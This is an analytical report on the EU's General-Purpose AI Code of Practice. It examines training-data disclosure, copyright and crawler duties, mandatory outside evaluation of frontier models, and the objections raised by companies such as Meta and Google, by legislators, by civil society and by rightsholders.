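The AI Office can ask for more information than the form requires. Signatories agree to supply "any additional information" that the Office needs for its tasks, under a power in Article 91 of the Act that also applies to non-signatories. The Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that the requests show that the Office expects companies to have their documentation ready.

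### How the data entries shrank

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, already required records that included the names of all web crawlers used, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *First draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, noted that some commercially sensitive categories of information would go only to the authorities.

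The European Commission's December draft required much more detail. A provider would have had to record who operated each crawler and how it treated websites' instructions. It would also have had to name every organisation that managed people creating or labelling data for it, and give the location and number of those workers. Finally, it would have had to state what fraction of the data came from each method and source. Most of this information would have gone only to the authorities.

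In March 2025 the drafters replaced that long table with a form with tick boxes and short descriptions. The European Commission's version dropped most of the names and all of the fractions. The final version in July made smaller changes, such as giving national authorities only a rougher count of data points.

| Information | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final form | Public template |
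|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of crawlers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Period of collection | Yes | No | No | Yes, for crawled data |
| Firms that supply human-made or labelled data | Names, places and numbers of workers | General description of methods and resources | General description of methods and resources | General description |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Names | General description | General description | Names, if on the market |
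| Products from which user data came | Yes | Yes | No | General description |
| Handling of copyrighted material | Yes | No separate entry | No separate entry | Yes, mainly opt-outs |
| Fraction of data from each source | Yes | No | No | No |

Several of the details that the drafters cut from the confidential form are in the public template. The drafters more likely cut them to avoid duplication than to protect secrets, since competitors can read the template's answers but could not have read the December entries. The final form, for instance, excuses a provider from explaining how it obtained the rights to third-party data if the public summary already does so. But neither document includes the fractions for each source, which come closest to a recipe.

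*Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, by the British nonprofit the Open Data Institute, credits the final code with more detail on how providers should describe their methods for obtaining and selecting data. That is fair for this one entry, which now explicitly includes testing and validation data, but the data section as a whole asks for far less than it did in December.

### Crawlers, opt-outs and outside evaluators

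The copyright chapter mainly covers signatories' conduct rather than disclosure. In the final European Commission text, they promise not to get around paywalls and to avoid websites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as persistent, large-scale copyright infringers. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. Signatories must also respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a work, if either a standards body has adopted them, or rightsholders widely use them and an EU-level process has produced general agreement on them.

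The disclosure duties are modest. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they comply with opt-outs, and must offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes, such as through a web feed. The European Commission's March draft required only "reasonable measures" to inform rightsholders, and listed publication and a feed as examples. Signatories can keep their copyright policy internal, although the code encourages them to publish a summary.

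A rightsholder can also complain if a signatory breaks its promises under the chapter. The signatory must provide a contact point and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. But a complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", and the signatory does not have to reveal whether a particular book or photograph was in its training data.

The March draft would have committed signatories that trained on works crawled by others, without the rightsholders' permission, to make reasonable efforts to find out whether those crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The drafters had already specified that this did not mean checking each work. The final chapter omits the measure and states only that copyright law still applies to such data. The public template restores a small part of it by requiring providers to describe the opt-outs honoured by their dataset suppliers,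 where applicable.

The code provides access to the training data itself only for outside evaluators. Appendix 3.4 of the safety and security chapter limits this access to "relevant training data", as appropriate for the risk and the method of testing. For example, a team testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon might need to know which virology papers the provider had removed, but would have little reason to see novels in the training data. Evaluators may publish their findings, but this does not entitle them to publish the data.

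For models with systemic risk, providers must also give the AI Office a high-level description of the training data in the Model Report. They must send this report without being asked, whereas the Office has to request the Model Documentation Form. Providers may redact the report only where national security law requires it, but Article 78 protects the confidentiality of its contents.

### Which duties go beyond Annex XI

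The eight data entries in the Model Documentation Form closely follow Annex XI, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain. The three entries that go to companies building on the model are the same three listed in Annex XII. The form is more specific in places. It sets a precision for the number of data points, which Annex XI does not, and it includes how the provider obtained the rights to the data, while Annex XI explicitly covers only how the provider obtained the data itself. These additions are small, and Article 53(1)(a) describes the annex as "a minimum", so it is hard to argue that the form goes far beyond the Act on training data.

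The code's safety chapter goes beyond Annex XI, which requires companies to describe their training data to the authorities. The chapter may require a company to show some of the data itself to private outside evaluators. Any legal basis for this has to come from the duty to evaluate models in Article 55. The code requires access only to a relevant part of the data, under a promise of confidentiality.

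The copyright chapter's rule on publishing crawler information also adds to the Act. Annex XI does not mention it, and Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a copyright policy but does not require it to publish how the policy works. The practical difference is small, though, because the public template already requires every provider to name its crawlers and describe their behaviour. A signatory's main extra task is to notify rightsholders of changes.

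The list of crawled domains is much more revealing. Only the template requires it, not Annex XI or the code. A company could reasonably object that the list goes further than Recital 107, which gives as examples a list of the main data collections and a narrative explanation of other sources. The Commission describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form", but that phrase is a poor fit for a downloadable file that may contain hundreds of thousands of names. This objection applies to the template rather than the code.

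### An example with two million domains

Suppose a large provider that has signed the code crawls two million domains and trains on text from all of them. This text makes up most of its 14 trillion tokens of training data.

If a provider crawled 2 million domains, the public would see the names of 200,000 of them. It would also learn the names of the crawlers, the months in which they ran, how they treated paywalls and robots.txt, and what types of site they visited. The provider would have to say only that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, not how much it took from any site. A small firm with the same crawl would name only 1,000 domains.

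The list might still account for most of the text. If the amount of text from each site were inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth-largest site supplied a tenth as much as the largest, the top 200,000 domains would hold about 85% of the text and the top 1,000 about half. Real crawls will differ, but such a list will generally be better at showing where most of the data came from than whose work is in it.

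The AI Office could read the same list. If it requested the data entries on the form, it would also learn that the total was 1.4 × 10^13 tokens. The entries would explain how the provider had selected and filtered the pages, looked for illegal content and addressed bias. National authorities would see the total rounded to 1 × 10^13. The form would not give either of them any more domain names. To get the full list of two million, the AI Office would have to request it as additional information and show why it was necessary.

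How much a rightsholder can learn depends largely on where her work appeared. A novelist who publishes stories on her own website will find the site on the list if it ranks 50,000th, but not if it ranks 900,000th. If it is listed, she will know that the provider trained on something from it, but not which stories. If it is not, she can ask the provider whether it used content from her site. The European Commission recommends that providers answer such requests, but they may refuse. Finding the crawler's name in her site's visitor logs might show that it copied her pages, but not that the provider trained on them.

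If her stories are on a large blogging platform, the list may contain only the platform's name, because the template requires only the main part of an address, such as "example.com". If someone copied her novel onto another site, she would have to guess which one. She would be better off if the novel were in a large public dataset, because the summary would link to the dataset and she could search it.

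A novelist can complain to a model provider if she has evidence that it ignored her opt-out. She can also use the AI Office's new complaint tool, which is open to any person or company, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office could act on a missing or badly completed training-data summary, but it would not search the data for her novel, so she would probably need a court for that. EU law on enforcing intellectual property lets judges order the disclosure of some information in infringement cases, but she would have to bring the case with the evidence she already had.

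## The case that the code goes too far

Companies made many of their most detailed objections to the code while it was still a draft, so a complaint from early 2025 may not apply to the text the Commission published in July. Several of the fullest objections are in the German parliament's lobby register, where organisations that lobby the parliament or the federal government publish their position papers.

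### Who objected, and to which draft

In early January 2025, when the second draft was under discussion, eight digital trade associations wrote to the Commission, arguing that the code would add requirements "of a political or legislative nature" that fell outside the AI Act (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). On 4 February, Joel Kaplan of Meta called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels. Kaplan said that Meta would not sign it as it stood, according to Turner in *EU's AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the same draft a "step in the wrong direction" and criticised its provisions on copyright and third-party testing.

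Google also lobbied in Berlin. Deutscher Bundestag's register page *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists six papers that Google Germany sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. Two of them set out the case against the second draft most directly. On 17 February Google sent the finance ministry its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. On 25 February it sent the digital ministry the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written jointly by several model providers. The providers warned that this paper might not fully express each company's views, so some of its points may not be Google's.

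Two more industry papers in the register are unsigned. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* covers the December 2024 text, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* covers the March 2025 text.

Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany GmbH, filed its papers under its own entry in the register of the Deutscher Bundestag (2026). They include a May 2025 call to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, a three-page criticism, sent on 5 September 2025, of the final code and related documents, and a 31-page submission to the Commission's consultation on the Digital Omnibus, dated 14 October 2025.

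Meta refused to sign on 18 July, and Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Google, however, announced on 30 July that it would sign. Walker conceded that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. He no longer mentioned third-party testing by name in the passage quoted in Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. xAI's charge of "over-reach", made the day after Google's announcement, was about the copyright provisions.

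### A bargain changed without a vote

The central objection is about who gets to decide how far to regulate AI models. The companies argue that the European Parliament and the member states negotiated this question and left providers free to choose between internal and outside testing. Meta wrote in September 2025 that the Act "intentionally does not mandate third-party pre-deployment testing". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* bases the same argument on the word "or" in recital 114.

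Google went further in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, complaining of ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". If outside testing was one of them, the objection is powerful, because a proposal that failed in the negotiations would have come back through a document that Parliament never voted on. But Google did not specify which ideas it meant. The joint paper gives an example of a rejected idea, which is liability for what other companies do with a model. On testing, these papers rely on the wording of the Act and offer no record of the negotiations.

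The objection does not depend entirely on that history. The AI Act is a package of compromises, and a duty to evaluate models is easier to accept if companies can choose how to meet it. If the code later removes that choice, the duty becomes more expensive than the one legislators agreed on. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written by providers, argues that the code should only help companies comply with what the "co-legislators have enshrined" in the Act. It also objects to committing companies to guidance and templates that the AI Office had not yet written.

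The same providers complained that the draft turned recitals into commitments, which is a little awkward because the objectors' best textual evidence on testing is a recital. They use recital 114 to confirm that Article 55 leaves a choice open, and they accuse the drafters of removing that choice, so the two arguments don't quite contradict each other. Whether a voluntary code may remove it is a separate legal question.

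Objectors argue that signing the code is voluntary in name only, because a company that declines is less certain whether it complies with the Act. The Commission's officials will naturally compare that company's methods with the code, so a measure that the Act does not require could become the standard even for companies that never agreed to it. The joint paper proposed separating the measures that count towards legal compliance from extras that signatories would only be encouraged to adopt.

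Meta also complained that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that could show by August 2026 that they complied would not be investigated for the previous year, while others could be fined for that year. Meta doubted that such retroactive fines would be legal.

Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large company can stay outside the code, but it must then design and defend its own way of complying with the AI Act. A smaller developer with few lawyers would probably find that much harder.

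### Queues and trade secrets

Even a company that accepted outside testing in principle might doubt that it could work at the required scale. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warns of "bottlenecks", and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* says there are few expert outside assessors. If several developers finished models in the same month, and each needed specialists in biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, they would compete for the same small teams and some releases would have to wait.

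The unsigned paper adds that the science of evaluation is young and still has no settled criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. A company's own safety engineers would have to set up access for the outsiders and help them find bugs, which takes time from other safety work. On this view, a mandate could make models less safe if the outside tests were poor. Neither paper gives a count of available evaluators, so neither establishes the size of the queue.

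In the joint paper, the providers objected most firmly to the December draft's call for "grey-box" and "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of a model's internals. They called this a "red line". They wanted outsiders to work only through an API, and they wanted to decide for themselves whether results became public. They also saw a conflict with the draft's own security rules, which required providers to guard their parameters closely. Meta made a similar point about the final code, arguing that access to unreleased versions with fewer safeguards creates "vulnerabilities towards adversaries". Attackers would most want to steal the "helpful-only" version, which testers need.

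The companies object to what several documents would have them disclose about training data. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asks that providers be allowed to give ranges instead of counts of data points on the confidential form, and to omit how they generate synthetic data. Meta objects mainly to the public template. It wrote that naming large datasets and the top 10% of domains would reveal companies' "secret recipes" and conflict with the Act's call for a general summary.

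Meta also said that a provider that has processed billions of data points cannot be certain it respected every copyright. If the provider claims full compliance, the claim may be false, but admitting doubt invites lawsuits. In October 2025 Meta added that the mixture of web, licensed and synthetic data makes comprehensive auditing "technically impracticable at scale".

The objection to the domain list is the strongest of these, because recital 107 gives it some support. The others are weaker. The template's copyright questions are mainly about opt-outs and do not require a declaration that all the data was lawful. Neither the template nor the form requires an audit of every item. Meta is still bound by the template even though it refused to sign the code. These papers provide no evidence of how much a competitor could learn from the required details.

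### Independent testing without a mandate

A company can oppose a duty to bring in third parties without opposing outside scrutiny. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* rejects mandatory third-party risk assessments but adds, "Independent testing should be preferred." It does not explain how the two differ. Google may have meant testing by a company's own staff who are independent of the developers, or testing by universities and public institutes rather than commercial firms. If it meant the latter, the final code partly meets its preference, because a qualified university laboratory could serve as the evaluator.

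The unsigned papers are more concrete. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* recommends that, once a model is released, the code should recognise external research, responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw to the company before making it public) and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* adds that outsiders could contribute to the company's own tests.

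The joint paper proposed that the code encourage formal outside assessment only when a provider both lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk and could not show that its model was no riskier than those already on the market. Under the earlier December draft, either condition was enough. The providers gave material relevant to national security as their example of missing information, which suggests that they could see a use for government testers in at least some cases.

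A bug bounty can draw on hundreds of people with unusual skills without delaying a model's release. But participants usually work with the public version of the model, with its safeguards in place, and their results tend to arrive after release. Bounties and disclosure programmes would complement the code's rules on access after release, but they could hardly replace the capability testing before release that Appendix 3.5 is meant to provide.

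### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Kaplan complained in February 2025 of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Meta, which released its Llama models as open-weight models, later made the argument in more detail.

A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot watch for misuse, change the safeguards or close accounts for copies running elsewhere, as a company running a closed model on its own servers can. Meta wrote that the code nevertheless appears to expect providers to assess and mitigate risks from systems that other people build on their models. It argued that, with more than a billion downloads of Llama, nobody could track or anticipate every use. The joint paper made a similar objection to a measure in the December draft that relied on licence terms to make other companies evaluate their systems.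 The providers said that such terms would contradict open-source principles and be impossible to comply with.

Meta also argued that the costs fall unevenly. Open developers often build on one another's work and may not know what data or computing power went into a component. Meta said the tools to trace all of this do not exist yet. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small developers most. Detailed disclosure also invites lawsuits, a risk that is harder to justify for a company that gives its model away. Meta counted about ten capable Chinese general-purpose models, six of them open, and said that such models may escape the systemic-risk rules because their developers used less computation.

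The objection to the code's access duty is weaker for open developers. Measure 3.5 lists publishing a model's parameters among the ways to give evaluators access after release, so an open developer can meet much of that duty by doing what it already does. The "red line" on deeper access is mainly a closed developer's objection, because anyone who has the parameters can calculate a model's activations, gradients and logits. Publishing the parameters may not meet the whole duty, though, because the measure also covers the version with the fewest safeguards, which an open developer may not have published.

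Publishing a model's weights does not satisfy the duty to have outsiders test the model before release. The fact that a provider cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them supports the code's requirement. If a model is dangerously good at designing pathogens, the provider needs to find out before publishing it.

Meta's point about later uses is harder to answer, but it is partly a complaint about the Act, since Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that stem from a model's use. A provider can also study the main ways people might misuse a model without tracking every download. Mitigation is more difficult, because an open developer that finds a problem after release can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. So the duties probably weigh more on open developers whose models pose systemic risk. Whether that is unfair depends on whether open release also increases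 the risk, a possibility Meta's papers don't really address.

For open-source models without systemic risk, the burden is much lighter, because the Act exempts them from the technical documentation duties. The complaint about Chinese models is about the Act's threshold, not the code, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Not all developers of open models share Meta's view. Mistral AI, a French company that has released many of its models with open weights, had already signed when Google did, according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). This counts against the claim that open developers cannot accept the code, though it doesn't prove that the burden is small.

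### What the final text changed, and what companies still oppose

The drafters accepted some of the companies' requests and refused others.

| What companies asked for | Draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outside testing before release optional | Second and third | Required, with exemptions for similarly safe models and failed searches | Refused |
| Limit evaluators to API access | Second | Deeper access where appropriate | Refused |
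| Let providers decide whether outside results become public | Second | Evaluators may publish, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days | Refused |
| Loosen the credentials for evaluation teams | Third | The listed credentials are only indicative, and any one is enough | Largely accepted |
| Reassess models after material changes, not every six months | Second | Six-monthly reassessment of the most capable models, without repeating work that is still valid | Partly accepted |
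| Remove large-scale discrimination from the risks that every provider must assess | Second | Not among the four listed risks | Accepted |
| Remove harmful manipulation from those risks | Third | Still listed | Refused |
| Drop checks on whether data suppliers respected copyright | Second | No such measure | Accepted |
| Give ranges, not counts, of data points | Third | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Mostly refused |

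The companies won more on paperwork and copyright than on outside testing, where all their main requests failed. But on copyright, the joint paper had also asked the drafters to soften "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts" in the rules on opt-outs, and by Meta's account the final chapter replaced "best efforts" with firm obligations.

Trade associations acknowledged the changes. Twelve of them called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. On the day the final text appeared, the German digital association Bitkom, which counts Meta among its members, welcomed a simpler code that was closer to the wording of the law. But its press release, *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), still warned of difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy.

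The version of Meta's register entry valid from 20 February to 31 March 2026 still listed revising the code, the Commission's guidelines and the training-data template among the company's aims. But by October 2025 Meta was already asking legislators to delete the whole of Chapter V, and it had written that neither guidance nor targeted reform could repair the rules. No redraft of the code, even one that repeated the Act word for word, would probably have won Meta's full support. This doesn't refute the charge of overreach, which other companies made without asking for the Act's rules on models to be removed.

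Google made a very similar complaint in 2026 about a different code, on marking AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. Responding to the second draft, Google objected to a requirement for at least two layers of marking, since the article requires only that content be marked in a machine-readable format. As with outside testing, the argument is that the law sets a goal and leaves the method open, while the code prescribes one. Google's response is not evidence that it still opposes outside evaluators for its own models, which it accepted when it signed the code for AI models in 2025.

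## The case for the duties, and the case that they are too weak

Two groups disagree with the companies. The code's chairs, the Commission and organisations such as the Partnership on AI defend the duties as a reasonable way to meet the Act's existing requirements. Several of the Act's negotiators, along with campaign groups and rightsholders, argue that the drafters gave up part of what the Act requires. Some people hold both views. In March 2025, Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, co-wrote a plea for mandatory outside testing, and in June he co-wrote an attack on the Commission's handling of the code. But the two positions partly depend on different readings of the Act, and they conflict on some questions.

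### Why a company's own tests may not be enough

The most familiar argument for outside testers is that companies have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its testers have wide discretion over how they test. A team that gives the model poor tools and only a few attempts may honestly report that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack. Soder and Oueslati point to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit incentives undermined internal checks.

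Other arguments hold even if everybody acts in good faith. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, whose members include large AI developers, welcomes outside evaluation because testing needs a broad range of expertise and because people will more readily believe that independent results are objective. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) adds that outsiders bring different methods. The point about trust applies even if outsiders find nothing new, because a regulator has reason to doubt a favourable result from the company that sells the model, even a correct one.

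To make this a legal argument, the defenders need to show that outside testing is already part of the "state of the art" in Article 55. Charnock and colleagues write that frontier companies "increasingly rely on external evaluations" to assess dangerous capabilities before release. Signatories of the code's safety chapter also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

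The weak point is that companies may hire outside testers for some models and some risks without anyone regarding this as the minimum for competent testing. The phrase "state of the art" also needs a good deal of interpretation. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (April 2026), Eder, Oueslati and colleagues were still working on how to establish what it requires. One of them, Marta Ziosi, had been a vice-chair of the drafting group.

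Soder and Oueslati also argue from other EU laws. Syringes and boilers need third-party assessment, and the Digital Services Act requires yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms, although the market for such assessments was also young. These precedents are a good answer to anyone who thinks the idea is extreme, but a poor one to Meta, which could cite the same laws as proof that EU legislators write the requirement down when they want it.

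### Turning a general duty into steps

Defenders also argue that somebody has to fill in the detail. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model, but does not specify how long the tests should last or what access the testers need. In the third draft of the code, published by the European Commission, the chairs wrote that "Measures should be specific", so that providers would clearly understand how to meet them. They also wanted measures to be hard to circumvent, and suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for their purpose.

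The European Commission says in its question-and-answer page on the final code that the code "does not impose obligations", creates no new ones and extends none. This is hard to accept for the outside-testing measure, because a signatory loses some freedom if a general duty allows several methods and the code picks one. Companies complain about the same detail that makes the code useful. The Commission is more convincing when it says that signing is voluntary and that non-signatories may comply in a different way.

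The chairs left some room for alternatives. In the safety chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that an approach that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. But the recital does not specify whether a signatory with such an approach could do without outside evaluators in the meantime.

### A burden for five to fifteen providers

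The chairs' defence of the cost depends on how many companies bear it. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text of the safety chapter, they say they drafted the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties, and that they repeatedly told the AI Office this. They had in mind the developers of models like OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most advanced in July 2025.

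Soder and Oueslati consider the cost of outside assessment minimal for companies of this size, compared with the millions or billions they spend on training. They add that somebody will pay to check a model anyway. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up building on a large developer's model usually has to accept the model as it is or not use it. If the developer pays for one independent assessment, hundreds of smaller firms need not each check whether the model is reliable.

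Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, argue that the strictest rules mostly reflect what the handful of companies they cover already do. Many of these companies had published safety frameworks under commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, had acknowledged that the code largely matched industry best practice. This supports the case for outside testing less than the case for the rest of the chapter, since a company can publish a safety framework without letting outsiders test its models.

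The best objection to the small-burden argument comes from the chairs themselves. The Act's computation threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to act, and listed what it could do:

- raise the threshold;
- set up a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption;
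- explore thresholds that use capabilities or other factors instead of computation alone;
- publish enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks specific to the most capable models.

The Commission's question-and-answer page, last updated on 20 July 2026, still gives 10^25 as the threshold.

Even if hundreds of models were above the threshold, the duties might burden far fewer companies. If ten developers had released 200 such models, many would be smaller or cheaper versions of others and could qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models. If 80 developers had released them, the chairs' premise would be wrong, because a newcomer would usually have no earlier model of its own to compare with and would need outside evaluators for its first release. So the claim that the burden is small was reasonable in 2025, but it stays true only if the Commission keeps the threshold near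 the frontier.

The chairs also made their support conditional on more staff for the AI Office. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment. They warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier. Model Reports from 15 providers would be of little use if the Office lacked the staff to read them critically.

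### The legislators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight of the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, about the third draft, in a letter that Fortune published. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, other members of the Parliament from the Greens to the centre-right, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. They thought the drafters were breaking the political bargain behind the Act by demanding too little, whereas companies often invoke the same bargain to argue that the code demands too much.

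The legislators complained about which risks a provider must assess. Fortune reported that the first draft of the code counted large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and that the second replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values. Both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft listed risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, only "for potential consideration". The legislators objected that this made mandatory duties "entirely voluntary", and wrote that "this was never the intention" of their agreement.

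In their letter, the legislators argued that the Act works in two steps. It first identifies which models pose systemic risk, by their capabilities or reach. The provider of such a model must then assess any systemic risk from it, including risks to fundamental rights and society. The legislators accused the drafters of confusing these steps by using the test for which models qualify to narrow the list of risks.

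The drafters had a serious argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants just as well as a strong one. But the legislators cited recital 110, which explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model because of its reach, which would achieve little if the provider could then ignore every risk that did not come from unusual capability. Neither the drafters' reading nor the legislators' fits the whole text well.

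Civil-society organisations made similar complaints. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the draft made privacy risks optional and left out environmental risks, although the 2025 International AI Safety Report had recognised both as systemic. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also addressed to Virkkunen, expresses alarm that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had moved to the voluntary list.

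The Commission promises signatories that enforcement will focus on "monitoring their adherence to the Code", and an official who is checking a company against the code has little reason to ask about a risk that the code treats as optional. This is a problem even if the code has no power to narrow the Act. The third draft stated that a provider must still assess and mitigate a systemic risk for which the code has no measure. The legislators' fear that optional risks would be forgotten is the reverse of the companies' fear that whatever the code includes will become compulsory in practice.

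The legislators got part of what they wanted. The final code does not restore large-scale discrimination to the risks that every signatory must assess, but it does require signatories to look for other systemic risks. The Partnership on AI welcomed the code's wider coverage, including of fundamental rights. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the text in July as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", but worried about how the Commission would implement it.

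The letter does not cover outside testing or training data, so it does little to settle the dispute over those two duties. Benifei had separately told a parliamentary committee on 17 February 2025 that he still had "serious concerns" about transparency on training data, as Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports. His remarks do not show what the negotiators had agreed about testers, so Google's claim that legislators had rejected some of the code's ideas remains unanswered on outside testing.

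### Who had access to the drafters

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz, a former director who had recently retired from the Commission, and Oueslati argued that the drafting process was weakening the code. They wrote that near the end of drafting, the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. In their view, the Commission had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced that it would not sign months before the text was final.

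They also thought the threats were largely bluff. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under the "right to be forgotten", and now processes them in huge numbers. Carmakers have often protested against emission limits and then met them. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) came to a similar conclusion after most of the large developers had signed. This pattern doesn't show that a given rule is feasible, since companies may also protest against rules that are unworkable.

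The most detailed account of the lobbying is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, published on 30 April 2025, as Euronews reported. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations took part mainly through large meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer, but could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, where participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

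The report also notes that Microsoft and Google used identical wording in their lobby papers to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The lobbying may have influenced this change, but the drafters had their own reason for it, based on the definition of systemic risk, and it is unclear from the papers which mattered more.

The campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the AI Office. One consultancy, the French firm Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. According to the insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what reached the chairs but no authority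 over the text. An academic quoted in the Observatory's report said the ties could be problematic but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers. Caroli and Uuk regretted that civil society had no workshops equivalent to those for providers, but called the provider workshops understandable because these companies would have to carry out the measures and could explain what was feasible. The AI Office chose chairs from outside the industry, partly because they had no financial interests in it.

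The results are also mixed. The duty on outside testing became firmer in March 2025, when lobbying was intense, and it survived into the final code. If the companies had simply dictated the text, that duty would have been the first thing to go. The accusation is more convincing on copyright. An insider told the Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced due diligence on other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information, and the final copyright chapter has no such measure.

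Nemitz and Oueslati reminded the Commission that it could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures. The Commission never used that power, and legislators removed it in July 2026.

### The rightsholders' case

A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders rejected the third draft in March 2025. They wrote in the *Joint statement on the third draft*, published by STM, an association of academic publishers, that "No Code would be better". They objected to the repeated phrase "reasonable efforts", to the reliance on robots.txt as the only opt-out that providers had to obey, and to a complaints process that did not require anybody to resolve a complaint.

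The final chapter met some of these objections, but on 30 July, 40 rightsholder organisations, including federations of writers, translators, composers, musicians, journalists and newspaper publishers, rejected the code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the public summary. IFPI, the record industry's international body, published their statement as *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), and the European Writers' Council published it as *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025).

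They argue from the Act's statement that the summary should help copyright holders exercise and enforce their rights. To do that, an author normally has to show that a provider used her work, and usually only the provider knows whether it did. The template does not identify works, so the author still cannot find out. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the Observatory that, without "full title-by-title transparency", authors can neither file complaints nor check whether anyone respected their opt-outs.

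Songwriters and translators whose work appears mainly on other people's websites will learn very little from a list of domains. A search by title can tell them more. The Observatory used a tool from the American magazine The Atlantic to search this way and found at least two of its books in LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta had used to train a model.

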